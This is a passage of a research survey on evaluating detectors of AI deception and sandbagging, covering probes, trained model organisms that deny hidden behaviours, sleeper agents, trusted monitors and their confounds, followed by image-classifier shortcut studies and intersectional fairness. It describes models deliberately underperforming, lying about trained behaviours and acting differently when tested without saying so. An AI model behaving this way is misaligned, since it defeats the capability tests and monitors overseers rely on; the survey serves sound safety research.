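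A second approach uses role-play. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* had models play deceptive and honest characters and identified the main differences in their activations. Probes restricted to these differences transferred better between datasets than probes on the full activations. Al Zami and colleagues added characters who deny what they know or honestly admit ignorance, and used the difference between the average activations for deceptive and honest characters as a detector. On Llama, this detector averaged 0.92 across datasets, against 0.73 for probes trained on a single dataset. It also beat such probes on Mistral and Gemma, but did worse on Qwen, at 0.45 against 0.56.

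The controls narrow the claim considerably. Among the identical denials on Llama, the role-play direction had an AUROC of 0.72, within the range of random directions. In the whole knowledge-report dataset, a direction built from the new characters alone flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but almost none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge. It was therefore responding to the words of a denial. With the denials left out, the direction that transferred best contrasted flatterers and yes-men with blunt critics and included no deceptive characters. What these directions have in common across datasets may be broader than deception.

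Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. All of them did poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies and on a set where the user had asked for falsehoods, so that a true statement counted as the violation. But a single probe trained on all of these data together did well on every kind. The model's activations therefore contain a general direction that separates truth from falsehood in all these data, alongside narrower ones that work for only some kinds.

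This doesn't yet give a detector for new lies, because the combined probe had trained on every kind it was tested on. Ying and colleagues can predict transfer very accurately, but only with the same information. For two probes with weights a and b, they calculate

similarity = (a · Σb) / √((a · Σa) × (b · Σb))

where Σ describes how the activations vary and vary together in the test data. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. When b is a probe trained on the test set's own kind of lie, the similarity explained 98% of the variation in the other probe's AUROC. But such a probe is nearly perfect on its own kind, so agreeing with it is almost the same as being right. To calculate the similarity, one needs labelled examples of the new lie, and with those one could simply measure the AUROC.

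### One probe for all lies or one for each kind

Because lies vary, Natarajan and colleagues recommend building a separate probe for each kind that matters. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure, and other pairs that phrased the contrast between honesty and dishonesty differently. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of replies by Gemma-2-9B.

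| Probe | How the researchers chose it | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction pair | In advance | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | On 150 separate examples from three of the datasets | 0.721 |
| Best-matched probe for each dataset | After testing all of them on that dataset | 0.797 |
| Probe trained on each dataset | On 80% of that dataset | At least 0.993 on nine of the ten |

In a comparison of 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the set of facts in the training data explained only 2.5%. Adding statements about new topics would therefore improve such a probe very little. Changing the kind of deception in the instruction can improve it a lot. On MASK questions whose answers the model knew, the standard probe scored 0.374 and the probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697. Matching the instruction to the kind of deception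 added almost nothing on the convincing game, where the standard probe already scored 0.984.

The average of 0.797 is optimistic for two reasons. First, the highest of 16 measured scores is likely to be inflated by chance. If all 16 probes were equally good on a dataset and each measured AUROC had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest would exceed their true value by 0.053 on average. Second, an operator who doesn't know what kind of lie is coming can't pick the probe that will suit it best, which would be a problem even with perfect measurements.

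Chance is not the whole explanation, though. When Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half, that probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. They also generated a test set for each of the 16 kinds, so they knew beforehand which probe matched each set. The matching probe beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 sets and ranked in the top three on eight, compared with three expected by chance. But the test replies again came from a model told to deceive in that particular way, so they are closer to the training data than uninstructed lies would be.

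An operator could avoid choosing one probe by running all 16 and flagging any reply that at least one of them flags. False alarms would then add up, as they do across the categories of a moderation service, but probably by less than if the probes' errors were independent, because some probes are near-duplicates. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. Near-duplicates add few false alarms, but they also catch few additional lies.

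Another option is to choose the detector based on what the transcript shows. EleutherAI's final system normally relied on the judge and the suspect model's self-assessment. It used its linear probe only if the transcript involved software tools and the judge had found no factual claims to check. This approach requires knowing the kind of situation in advance, but not the kind of lie.

If an operator can name the lie in advance and produce examples of it, training on those examples works much better than choosing any probe trained on other lies. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, training on 100 transcripts of instructed deception, using the reply and one layer of activations, gave an average AUROC of 0.92 on that kind of lie. Training on thirty times as many gave only 0.67 on other kinds. Some of the 0.92 probably reflects the style of the dataset, because probes that read only the text,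 trained on more data, reached 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model. An operator would therefore still have to test such a detector on examples of the same lie from another source.

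## Detectors of deliberate underperformance and deceit that tracked something else

Researchers studying lie detectors usually have to produce the lies themselves, and their method can give all the lies something in common besides dishonesty. For example, if one model writes all the lies and another writes all the honest replies, a detector can pass the test by recognising which model wrote each reply. Detectors of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, have failed for this reason and several similar ones.

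Bloom and Cooney explain in *White Box Control at UK AISI* that sandbagging matters because developers use tests of a model's abilities to decide which safeguards it needs, so a model that hid a dangerous ability could be released without them. But real examples are scarce. When their colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) searched data from its past tests, covering many models and tasks, they found no evidence of sandbagging. Researchers therefore build model organisms, models they prompt or train to show the behaviour they want to study. The quickest method is to tell a model to do badly. The AISI team also trained backdoored models, which underperform only when a trigger phrase appears, and password-locked models, which underperform unless a password appears.

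### Recognising the model instead of the deception

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested probes that read embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text. The probes caught 89% of the deceptive texts (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%) when the test mixed text from different models, but 2% (0% to 8%) when the deceptive and honest texts came from the same model.

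To test what the probes had learned, the researchers compared honest text from one model with honest text from another. Neither text contained deception, so a probe that detects only deception should do no better than chance, but the probes separated the texts with high accuracy. Recognising the model was therefore enough to pass the mixed test, and the fall to 2% suggests that the probes had learned little else. A deployed monitor often watches a single model, so it can't use the model's identity to tell lies from honest replies. The same-model result is therefore the better guide to how a monitor will perform in use.

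At a threshold that flags 5% of honest texts, a probe with no information about deception would also catch about 5% of deceptive ones. That is within the interval for the observed recall of 2%, so the low recall doesn't mean the probes were systematically wrong.

The same confound can arise when all the text comes from one model organism. Bloom and Cooney's team trained some of their organisms to underperform by imitating the answers of Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model. The deliberately bad answers may have the smaller model's style, and a detector could learn to recognise that style.

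In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained add-ons that make a model report behaviours it has learned. With these add-ons, two AISI models that had been trained to sandbag reported sandbagging unusually often. The researchers could not conclude that the add-ons had detected sandbagging, because the AISI models might share a training method or a style of response with the models used to train the add-ons. They also had no harmless model of the same type to use as a control.

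### Wrong answers that look suspicious

Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in trusted monitoring, where a language model the developers trust reads another model's work and rates how suspicious it is. The ratings had a correlation of −0.66 with correctness, so wrong answers tended to be rated as more suspicious. Correctness can account for about 44% of the variation in the ratings (the square of the correlation).

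The usual way of labelling sandbagging makes this mistake more likely. Bloom and Cooney's team counted an answer as sandbagging only if the model was right without the instruction to underperform and wrong with it, so every positive example was a wrong answer. A monitor that flagged every wrong answer would catch all the positive examples, and its false positive rate would equal the model's ordinary error rate. Its AUROC would be (1 + 0.90)/2 = 0.95 if the model normally got 90% of questions right, and 0.73 if it got 46% right.

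The second figure is close to one of the team's results. Llama-3.3-70B normally solved 46% of a set of hacking exercises, and a language model monitoring its transcripts for sandbagging had an AUROC of 0.74. The calculation assumes that the honest transcripts failed at the ordinary rate, and only 17 transcripts counted as sandbagging. The monitor may have used other evidence too, but recognising failure would have been enough to reach its score.

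Probes did much better on these exercises, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. Some of their false alarms still involved mistakes, including code that the model probably knew was wrong but wrote after many failed attempts, and mentions of a file that someone had "incorrectly redacted". The probes also had an advantage over the language model they were compared with, which was not shown the instruction to do badly. Activations at later tokens can carry information from that instruction, so a probe may detect the instruction rather than the underperformance.

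Psychologists test for feigned impairment by looking for scores far below chance on multiple-choice tests. A person who knows none of the answers should score around chance, so a much lower score suggests that they recognised the right answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models and found that, when told to underperform, they favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answer. A model that always picks option B will score near chance if the right answers are spread evenly, so the test will miss the underperformance.

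*Same Question, Different Lies* proposes asking each question in several forms, on the premise that a model lacking an ability will be confused in a consistent way, while one feigning weakness will choose inconsistently. Lin and colleagues report that this kind of check caught 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false positive rate, so the text does contain some evidence of sandbagging. But a model that sandbags by a fixed rule, such as always choosing B, might pass.

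### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

These controls help show what a detector responds to, but they assume that the model organism is deceiving someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this is often unclear. They focus on strategic deception, an attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. Telling the two apart requires changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour adapts to what the target believes.

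A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably following a conditioned reflex rather than deceiving strategically. The same may be true of "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) predicted this misbehaviour with AUROCs above 0.99, using probes built from generic pairs such as "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" If the models were following a reflex, that result is weak evidence about strategic deception.

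Role-play creates a different ambiguity. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a scene from a story that described the agent's posture and unwavering gaze. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. All except Gemma found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The question itself may have made the models suspicious, but Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the MASK prompts even when asked only about the author's job.

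A model writing fiction may not be trying to fool anyone, any more than an actor is. Standard instruction-pair probes raise false alarms on fiction and role-play. They are trained on instructions to pretend, so they may detect a dishonest character instead of a real attempt to deceive. An operator will count a false alarm if such a probe flags a villain's lie in a story that a user asked for, while a researcher will count a success if it flags the Secret Service agent's lie in MASK. A probe can therefore score well on a test made up of role-played lies because of the same response that causes false alarms in use.

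A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. This did not happen when they told it to pretend to be Qwen, and asking it to stop role-playing almost always ended its MASK personas. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was not a lie. They modelled this experiment on the convincing game in Liars' Bench, where one standard probe had an AUROC of 1.00. If prompts changed beliefs there too, the probe was partly detecting something other than lies.

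Faulty labels may also have made detectors look worse than they are. In the same benchmark's harm-pressure questions, a user says the correct answer will help build a bioweapon and asks for a single letter. Gemma-3-27B often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. This was hardly an attempt to deceive anyone, so a detector of strategic deception should not flag it. Other models may have behaved differently.

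### Thirteen organisms with verified beliefs

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set out to build model organisms whose beliefs they could check. They count any false statement the model disbelieves as a lie, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. They examined seven existing families of model organisms with public weights and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The creators of one password-locked set had written that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

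The base model can also be a problem. Without any relevant training, Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of questions about them, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. A confession or denial from Llama is therefore poor evidence of what it believes about itself.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Between them, the organisms showed seven hidden behaviours, such as assuming that the user is a woman or deliberately failing maths questions asked in English. For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described it and told the model to deny it when asked. They collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, had GPT-5.5 correct inconsistencies, and trained the model on those responses without the prompt. The organisms mention the hidden behaviour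 in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but deny it in the answer.

The researchers kept only test transcripts in which the reasoning showed the belief. But training had taught the models to write such reasoning, so the researchers also set tasks that required the belief without asking about it. In one, a user asked for a sentence about a trip to the bakery to be translated into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms showed the intended belief in 60% of these tasks on one Qwen model and 78% on the other, compared with 49% for the male version from Liars' Bench. The maths organisms reasoned about sandbagging on 94% of new maths questions.

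### Lies prompted and lies trained in

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. The first was the standard instruction-pair probe. For the second, the did-you-lie probe, the model was asked whether it lied in its last message, and the probe read the activations at its yes-or-no answer. For the third, the model was asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspect reply, and the detector used the log-probabilities, which measure how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no". The fourth was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's reasoning and answer.

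To test the detectors on prompted lies, the researchers took trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then added one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty or one of 64 encouraging lying. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's score and a general index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

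On the trained organisms, the three detectors that rely on activations or log-probabilities did much worse. The table gives median scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so random guessing scores 0.50.

| | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
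| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Thresholds account for part of the fall. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. At that setting the instruction-pair probe was barely better than chance, although it still ranked a lie above an honest reply in three quarters of pairs. The probe's creators had earlier reported catching at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%, but when Cooney and colleagues corrected an apparent error in the code that set the threshold, the figure on a role-play dataset fell to 73.2%.

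The comparison in the table changes both how the lies were produced and what they were about. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave an untrained Qwen model the system prompts for the gender behaviour. The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated questions did no better than on the trained organisms, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so training can't be the main reason they failed on this behaviour. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85, so its weakness on the trained gender organisms probably comes from the training.

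The instruction-pair probe may have been detecting instructions rather than lies. In the trivia test, lies and honest replies followed different system prompts. With the gender prompt, the same instructions presumably came before both, so a probe that detected an instruction to lie could not separate them.

### When the reasoning states the lie

The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms, but the researchers had selected transcripts in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which favours a judge that reads the reasoning. On the prompted trivia lies, it scored between 0.74 and 0.99 on models that write out their reasoning, but only between 0.52 and 0.60 on four older models that don't, Llama-3.3-70B and three versions of Gemma. Because these four models rank near the bottom of the capability index, the gap explains some of the judge's apparent improvement with capability.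 The judge scored 0.87 on Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning but ranks slightly below Llama-3.3-70B.

A model can behave differently in tests without mentioning that it is being tested. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints, a kind of Python annotation, more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled their main model's reasoning until they detected no mention of being tested. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and in a smaller model the gap was 65 points. A monitor that searched the reasoning for such mentions would have missed this difference in behaviour.

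Labels taken from a model's written reasoning have the same weakness. Smith and colleagues point out that these labels mark a response as honest whenever the model deceives without writing about it, so a detector that only recognises talk of deceiving would look perfect. They consider such labels sound for current models, which struggle to carry out complex deception without writing it down, but expect this to change as models do more reasoning internally.

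Probes can depend on telltale words too. In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. Probes with no useful evidence would have scored about 0.5, so something in the remaining text led these probes to usually rank benign examples as more malicious than malicious ones.

### How faulty labels change a comparison

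An invented example shows how faulty labels can lower one detector's score and raise another's. Suppose a test contains 100 replies from fine-tuned models, all labeled as lies, and 100 honest replies from the original model. Only 60 of the replies labeled as lies contradict what the model believes, and the other 40 are reflexes. One detector flags those 60 and nothing else, and another flags every reply from a fine-tuned model. The table gives their balanced accuracy.

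| | Flags only real lies | Flags all fine-tuned text |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty labels | 80% | 100% |
| Corrected labels | 100% | 86% |
| Faulty labels, honest replies from the fine-tuned models | 80% | 50% |

A developer who relied on the faulty labels would choose the wrong detector. Correcting the labels reverses the detectors' ranking. Taking the honest replies from the same fine-tuned models also reverses it, without correcting any labels, and is often easier because it doesn't require establishing what a model believes.

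Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much labelling errors affect published results. They asked another model to check the answer key for the harm-pressure questions given to Llama. That model disagreed with the key on 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If each disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only (66% + 87%)/2 = 76.5%. But a model can believe a wrong answer and still lie by contradicting it, so an error in the key doesn't always make the label wrong.

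### Controls for each confound

Lin and colleagues recommend three controls: testing on text from the same model, accounting for whether answers are correct, and comparing one set of honest text with another. The other confounds need separate controls.

| What the detector may track | Control | Result if it tracks only that |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the text | Take lies and honest text from one model, then compare honest text from two | It fails on the one model and separates the two |
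| Wrong answers | Compare deliberate errors with honest mistakes on equally hard questions | It flags both equally |
| An instruction to lie | Compare lies with honest replies to the same instruction | It can't separate them |
| Traces of fine-tuning | Include models fine-tuned on harmless behaviour | It flags them too |
| Fiction or role-play | Include stories that users openly asked for, with honest and lying characters | It flags the stories |
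| Words that announce the behaviour | Remove or rephrase them, or hide the reasoning | It no longer catches the behaviour |

None of these controls can show whether the organism is lying or responding automatically. To determine that, researchers need evidence about the organism, such as results from the translation task, or experiments that vary what the target of the deception believes.

Controlling for one confound can introduce another. To get lies and honest replies from the same model, researchers usually change its instructions or its training, and a detector can then track that change instead of the lying. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which the AI Security Institute addressed this problem. One team trained five models, and another had to find the ones that were sandbagging. Some of the five were harmless decoys. Both the decoys and the sandbagging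 models could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, so noticing that someone had altered a model would not reveal whether it was sandbagging.

Cooney and colleagues built a similar control into their questions. They asked an organism that hides the user's gender whether it knew the user's age or hair colour, and it truthfully said it did not. The same model therefore gives both the lie and the honest reply, in nearly the same words. But a detector could still pass by recognising questions about gender. Their questions for four other organisms reduce this risk. Each set is about a behaviour that only one of the four has, so the same denial can be a lie from one organism and true from another.

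## Image classifiers under several distribution shifts at once

People who test lie detectors can rarely change one property of a reply without changing another. Images are easier to control because researchers can paste any object onto any background or choose photographs by their labels. This lets them measure whether several distribution shifts reduce a classifier's accuracy more together than separately.

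### Waterbirds and worst-group training

The best-known example, a dataset called Waterbirds, has only one shortcut, the background. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most birds in the training set appear on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard classifier averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on the combination of bird type and background where it did worst.

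The researchers tried to fix this with group DRO, the method that later raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. Used alone, it raised accuracy in the worst cell on Waterbirds to 76.9%, but it did not help with a similar problem in photographs of celebrities, where accuracy in the worst cell stayed at 41.1%. A large network can fit every training image perfectly, and once the loss is close to zero in every cell, group DRO has no weak cell to concentrate on.

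Stopping the training early prevented this perfect fit. With early stopping, group DRO reached 86.0% accuracy in the worst cell on Waterbirds and 88.3% on the celebrity photographs. On a text task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, it reached 77.7%, compared with 65.7% for standard training. Average accuracy fell by one to four points. Early stopping without group DRO left the worst cell on Waterbirds at 6.7%.

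### Two shortcuts in one dataset

Most real images contain more than one potential shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, therefore built UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each image shows a car on a background with a second object beside it. The classifier must decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images. The two vary independently, so both match in 90.25% of images and neither matches in 0.25%.

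A standard classifier got 97.6% right on data with those proportions. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was unusual for the car, 11.2 points when only the object was unusual, and 69.2 points when both were. A developer who tested each shortcut separately and added up the losses would have expected about 71% accuracy when both were unusual, but the classifier got only 28% right.

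Li and colleagues then applied group DRO with labels for one shortcut or both. The table shows accuracy in each cell, calculated from their published results.

| | Standard | Group DRO, background labels | Group DRO, object labels | Group DRO, both | Last Layer Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both usual | 99.2% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 97.0% |
| Background unusual | 82.3% | 91.8% | 64.3% | 80.7% | 94.6% |
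| Object unusual | 86.4% | 69.1% | 95.2% | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Both unusual | 28.4% | 39.5% | 40.8% | 75.2% | 90.8% |
| Average of the four | 74.1% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 84.1% | 94.1% |

Group DRO with background labels made the classifier much better on unusual backgrounds and much worse on unusual objects. With object labels, the opposite happened. A developer who tested only the shortcut they were trying to remove would have seen an improvement in either case. The average over a balanced test set hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the trade-off either.

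Some methods avoid labelling shortcuts by trying to infer them from a partly trained classifier. On UrbanCars, these methods also reduced reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on the other, because the classifier learned the two at different times. After one pass through the training data, its answers matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. A method that examined the classifier after the first pass therefore mostly found the background shortcut and strengthened the object shortcut.

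The Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' own method, did best. It swaps backgrounds or objects in copies of the training images and trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered copy. For a new image, it gives more weight to the layers trained on copies that resemble it. The method doesn't require labels for every image, but developers have to know in advance which shortcuts to alter.

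### Why the losses did not add up

The 69-point loss can arise even if each shortcut changes the classifier's score by a fixed amount, so it doesn't prove that the two shortcuts make each other worse. Suppose the car itself contributes 2 points towards the right answer, while the background and the object each add 1.5 points if they match the car and subtract 1.5 if they don't. The classifier is right when the total, called the margin, is above zero.

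| | Uses both shortcuts | Ignores the background |
|---|---|---|
| Both usual | 5 | 3.5 |
| Background unusual | 2 | 3.5 |
| Object unusual | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both unusual | −1 | 0.5 |

The first classifier passes both separate tests but fails whenever the background and object are both unusual. Training it to ignore the background fixes that failure. But it also cuts the margin from 2 to 0.5 when only the object is unusual, because the matching background had helped offset the misleading object. If the scores contain noise, the classifier will now make more mistakes on those images.

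In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) proved that margins follow this rule in a simplified linear model. There, removing another shortcut never lowers accuracy in the worst cell, although it can lower it elsewhere. Real networks behaved similarly. Alavi trained a network to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial shortcuts, and measured how much each shortcut moved each image's margin. Adding up these effects explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy when several shortcuts changed together.

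Alavi also added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut. Removing the background shortcut raised accuracy in the worst cell from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading.

The UrbanCars results are roughly what this rule predicts. If the scores are normally distributed, an accuracy of 99.2% corresponds to an average margin of 2.4 standard deviations. By the same calculation, an unusual background reduces the margin by about 1.5 standard deviations and an unusual object by about 1.3. Together they reduce it to about −0.4, which corresponds to an accuracy of 35%. A logistic distribution, which has heavier tails, gives 20%. The measured accuracy of 28% lies between the two predictions, so we don't need to assume that the shortcuts interact.

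When a network relies on many shortcuts, testing them separately can miss them all. In another experiment, Alavi trained networks on images with eight shortcuts, then randomised one at a time and counted how many predictions changed. In three of five runs this test found no shortcuts, because the other seven were enough to keep the predictions the same. Measuring the change in the margin revealed all eight. Anyone testing a monitor can take the same precaution by recording how far the score moves as well as whether the verdict changes.

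### Three kinds of shift

UrbanCars combines two shifts of the same kind. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, combined different kinds. They illustrate these with dSprites, a dataset of simple coloured shapes. The classifier has to name the shape, which is a square, an ellipse or a heart. The shape's colour, its size and the background colour also have three possible values each, which gives 81 combinations. All of them are equally common in the test set, but the training set can depart from this in three ways:

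- A **spurious correlation** links an attribute to the label. Nearly all squares are red, nearly all ellipses yellow and nearly all hearts blue, with 1% of the examples breaking the pattern.
- In **low data drift**, some values of an attribute are rare. There are far fewer red shapes than yellow or blue ones, for example.
- In an **unseen data shift**, some values are missing. The training set may contain no blue shapes at all.

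The researchers combined shifts by applying each one to a different attribute. For example, the shape's colour might correlate with the label while purple backgrounds were missing from the training set. Unlike Li and colleagues, they never applied the same kind of shift to two attributes at once.

With three attributes, there are nine single shifts, 18 pairs of shifts and six triples, so each dataset has 33 training sets. The researchers used five datasets, three synthetic and two of photographs, for a total of 165 pairs of training and test data. They added three collections in which shifts occur naturally: wildlife photographs from different camera traps, satellite images from different regions and years, and tissue samples from different hospitals.

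They compared 26 methods on these 168 pairs, training more than 100,000 models. The methods included ordinary networks of several designs, group DRO, techniques for removing shortcuts, and augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). They also tested ready-made vision-language models without further training.

### When another shift costs almost nothing

Accuracy tended to fall as the number of shifts rose. Low data drift and unseen data shift were harder together than either was alone. But a spurious correlation alone was considerably harder than those two combined, and adding either one to a spurious correlation barely lowered accuracy further.

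A floor on accuracy may explain this. A classifier that identifies shapes by colour alone gets a third of the dSprites test images right, because each colour appears with its usual shape a third of the time. Removing purple backgrounds from the training set can't lower its accuracy further, since it doesn't use the background. In UrbanCars, the classifier still got more than 80% right when one shortcut was misleading, so a second misleading shortcut could lower its accuracy much further. The number of shifts is therefore a poor predictor of the drop in accuracy unless we also know how close the classifier already is to failing.

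Differences in training set size complicate the comparison. Some combinations of attributes are scarce, so in SmallNorb, one of the synthetic datasets, the training set had 127 images for a spurious correlation and 1,600 for low data drift. To compare the shifts fairly, Jeon and colleagues relied mainly on dSprites and a set of celebrity photographs, where the training sets were nearly equal in size. So the evidence that a spurious correlation dominates the other shifts comes largely from these two datasets.

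### Ranking methods with a single shift

Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, even if it was designed for only one. A test with a single shift can therefore help a developer choose between methods, even if it overstates how well the chosen method will work in use.

Two simple measures, pretraining and data augmentation, helped most. Across the five controlled datasets and all the shifts, ResNet18, a small standard network, averaged 62.4% when trained from scratch. Group DRO raised this only to 63.3%, while the best augmentation method raised it to 71.5%. Pretraining ResNet18 on a large collection of photographs raised its average to 81.5%, and the best augmentation method then raised it to 85.9%.

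The ranking carried over only partly to the three natural datasets. Jeon and colleagues give average accuracy on both the controlled and the natural datasets for 20 pre-trained networks and methods, and the rank correlation between the two averages is 0.54. The best augmentation method ranked first on the controlled datasets and second on the natural ones, while a vision transformer, a different type of network, went from 15th to first.

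The advantage of augmentation on the natural collections also depends on the baseline. Pre-trained networks with augmentation averaged 68.3%, compared with 61.6% for ResNet18. But the reported memory use of the augmentation methods on the wildlife photographs exactly matches that of ResNet50, a larger network, which suggests they were run on ResNet50. That network reached 67.8% without augmentation, so the real gain may be only half a percentage point.

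For the vision-language models, rankings on the controlled datasets did not predict rankings on the natural ones. LLaVA-1.5 had the highest average accuracy on the controlled datasets, at 88.2%, and the lowest on the natural ones, at 24.0%. Fine-tuning it on the wildlife photographs raised its accuracy on them from 4.6% to 91.1%, so its earlier errors came mostly from a lack of knowledge of the subject. Its accuracy on dSprites also ranged from 49% to 86% depending on the wording of the prompt.

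Other studies disagree about how far gains carry over. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) found that models of engineering processes, and methods for adapting them, behaved consistently when two parameters shifted instead of one. But *OoD-Bench* (2022) compared methods on two groups of benchmarks, each dominated by a different kind of shift, and found that those strong on one kind had limitations on the other. *Beyond Static Evaluations* (2023) found that one model's advantage over another can also disappear when the same kind of shift becomes only slightly stronger.

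Jeon and colleagues' finding also does not rule out that reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another, as happened on UrbanCars. They never gave a classifier two spurious correlations at once, and they measured average accuracy on balanced test sets. On UrbanCars, standard training and group DRO with labels for one shortcut had almost the same average accuracy, even though group DRO had moved the errors from one cell to another.

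### Text classifiers and monitors

Much less is known about combined shifts in text. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of the shortcuts language models take when they learn from examples in a prompt, lists how coexisting shortcuts affect one another as a question for future research. *MiMu* (2025) studied several shortcuts at once in transformers, the type of network behind language models, using both images and text. When a strong shortcut was combined with a weak one, performance fell between the levels seen with each alone, possibly because the weak one made the model rely less on the strong one. A second shortcut may sometimes reduce the damage, but *MiMu* left the interaction for later work.

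Alavi tested the remedy on text, using a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another and a challenge set designed to defeat superficial rules. With standard training, the model scored 59.0%. Training on 12 kinds of rewritten sentences raised the score to 64.7%, while training on only the kinds identified from the model's mistakes raised it to 62.8%. When developers can produce rewrites easily, covering many possible shortcuts may work better than trying to identify the important ones first.

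Jeon and colleagues' results may not apply to monitors, and the difference between images and text is only one reason. Their test sets contain every combination of attributes equally often, whereas in real traffic attacks are rare and a few combinations account for most requests. Jeon and colleagues also varied only three attributes besides the label, each with two to five values, while a request to a chatbot can vary in topic, format, length, language and much else. A comparable experiment on monitors would need examples of every combination, including those missing from the Gemini test sets, such as long but harmless discussions of security.

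Combined shifts may at least be easier to detect. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) used statistical tests to compare new data with old. At the lowest level of change, which affected 10% of the data, no test detected rotated, moved or enlarged images at any sample size. When the mix of classes changed as well, two of the tests detected the shift with 50 examples. Detecting a shift does not show whether a classifier is making more mistakes, so an operator would still have to label some of the new data and measure the error rate in each cell.

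## Intersectional fairness and groups that pass only when tested separately

American courts had to decide whether to examine combinations of groups long before computer scientists did. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) discussed three cases in which Black women sued their employers. She argued that judges who considered race and sex one at a time could miss discrimination against people at the intersection of the two.

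In DeGraffenreid v General Motors, five Black women challenged a system that laid off workers by seniority. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a later recession. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired white women before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company. It also refused to let them combine the two claims.

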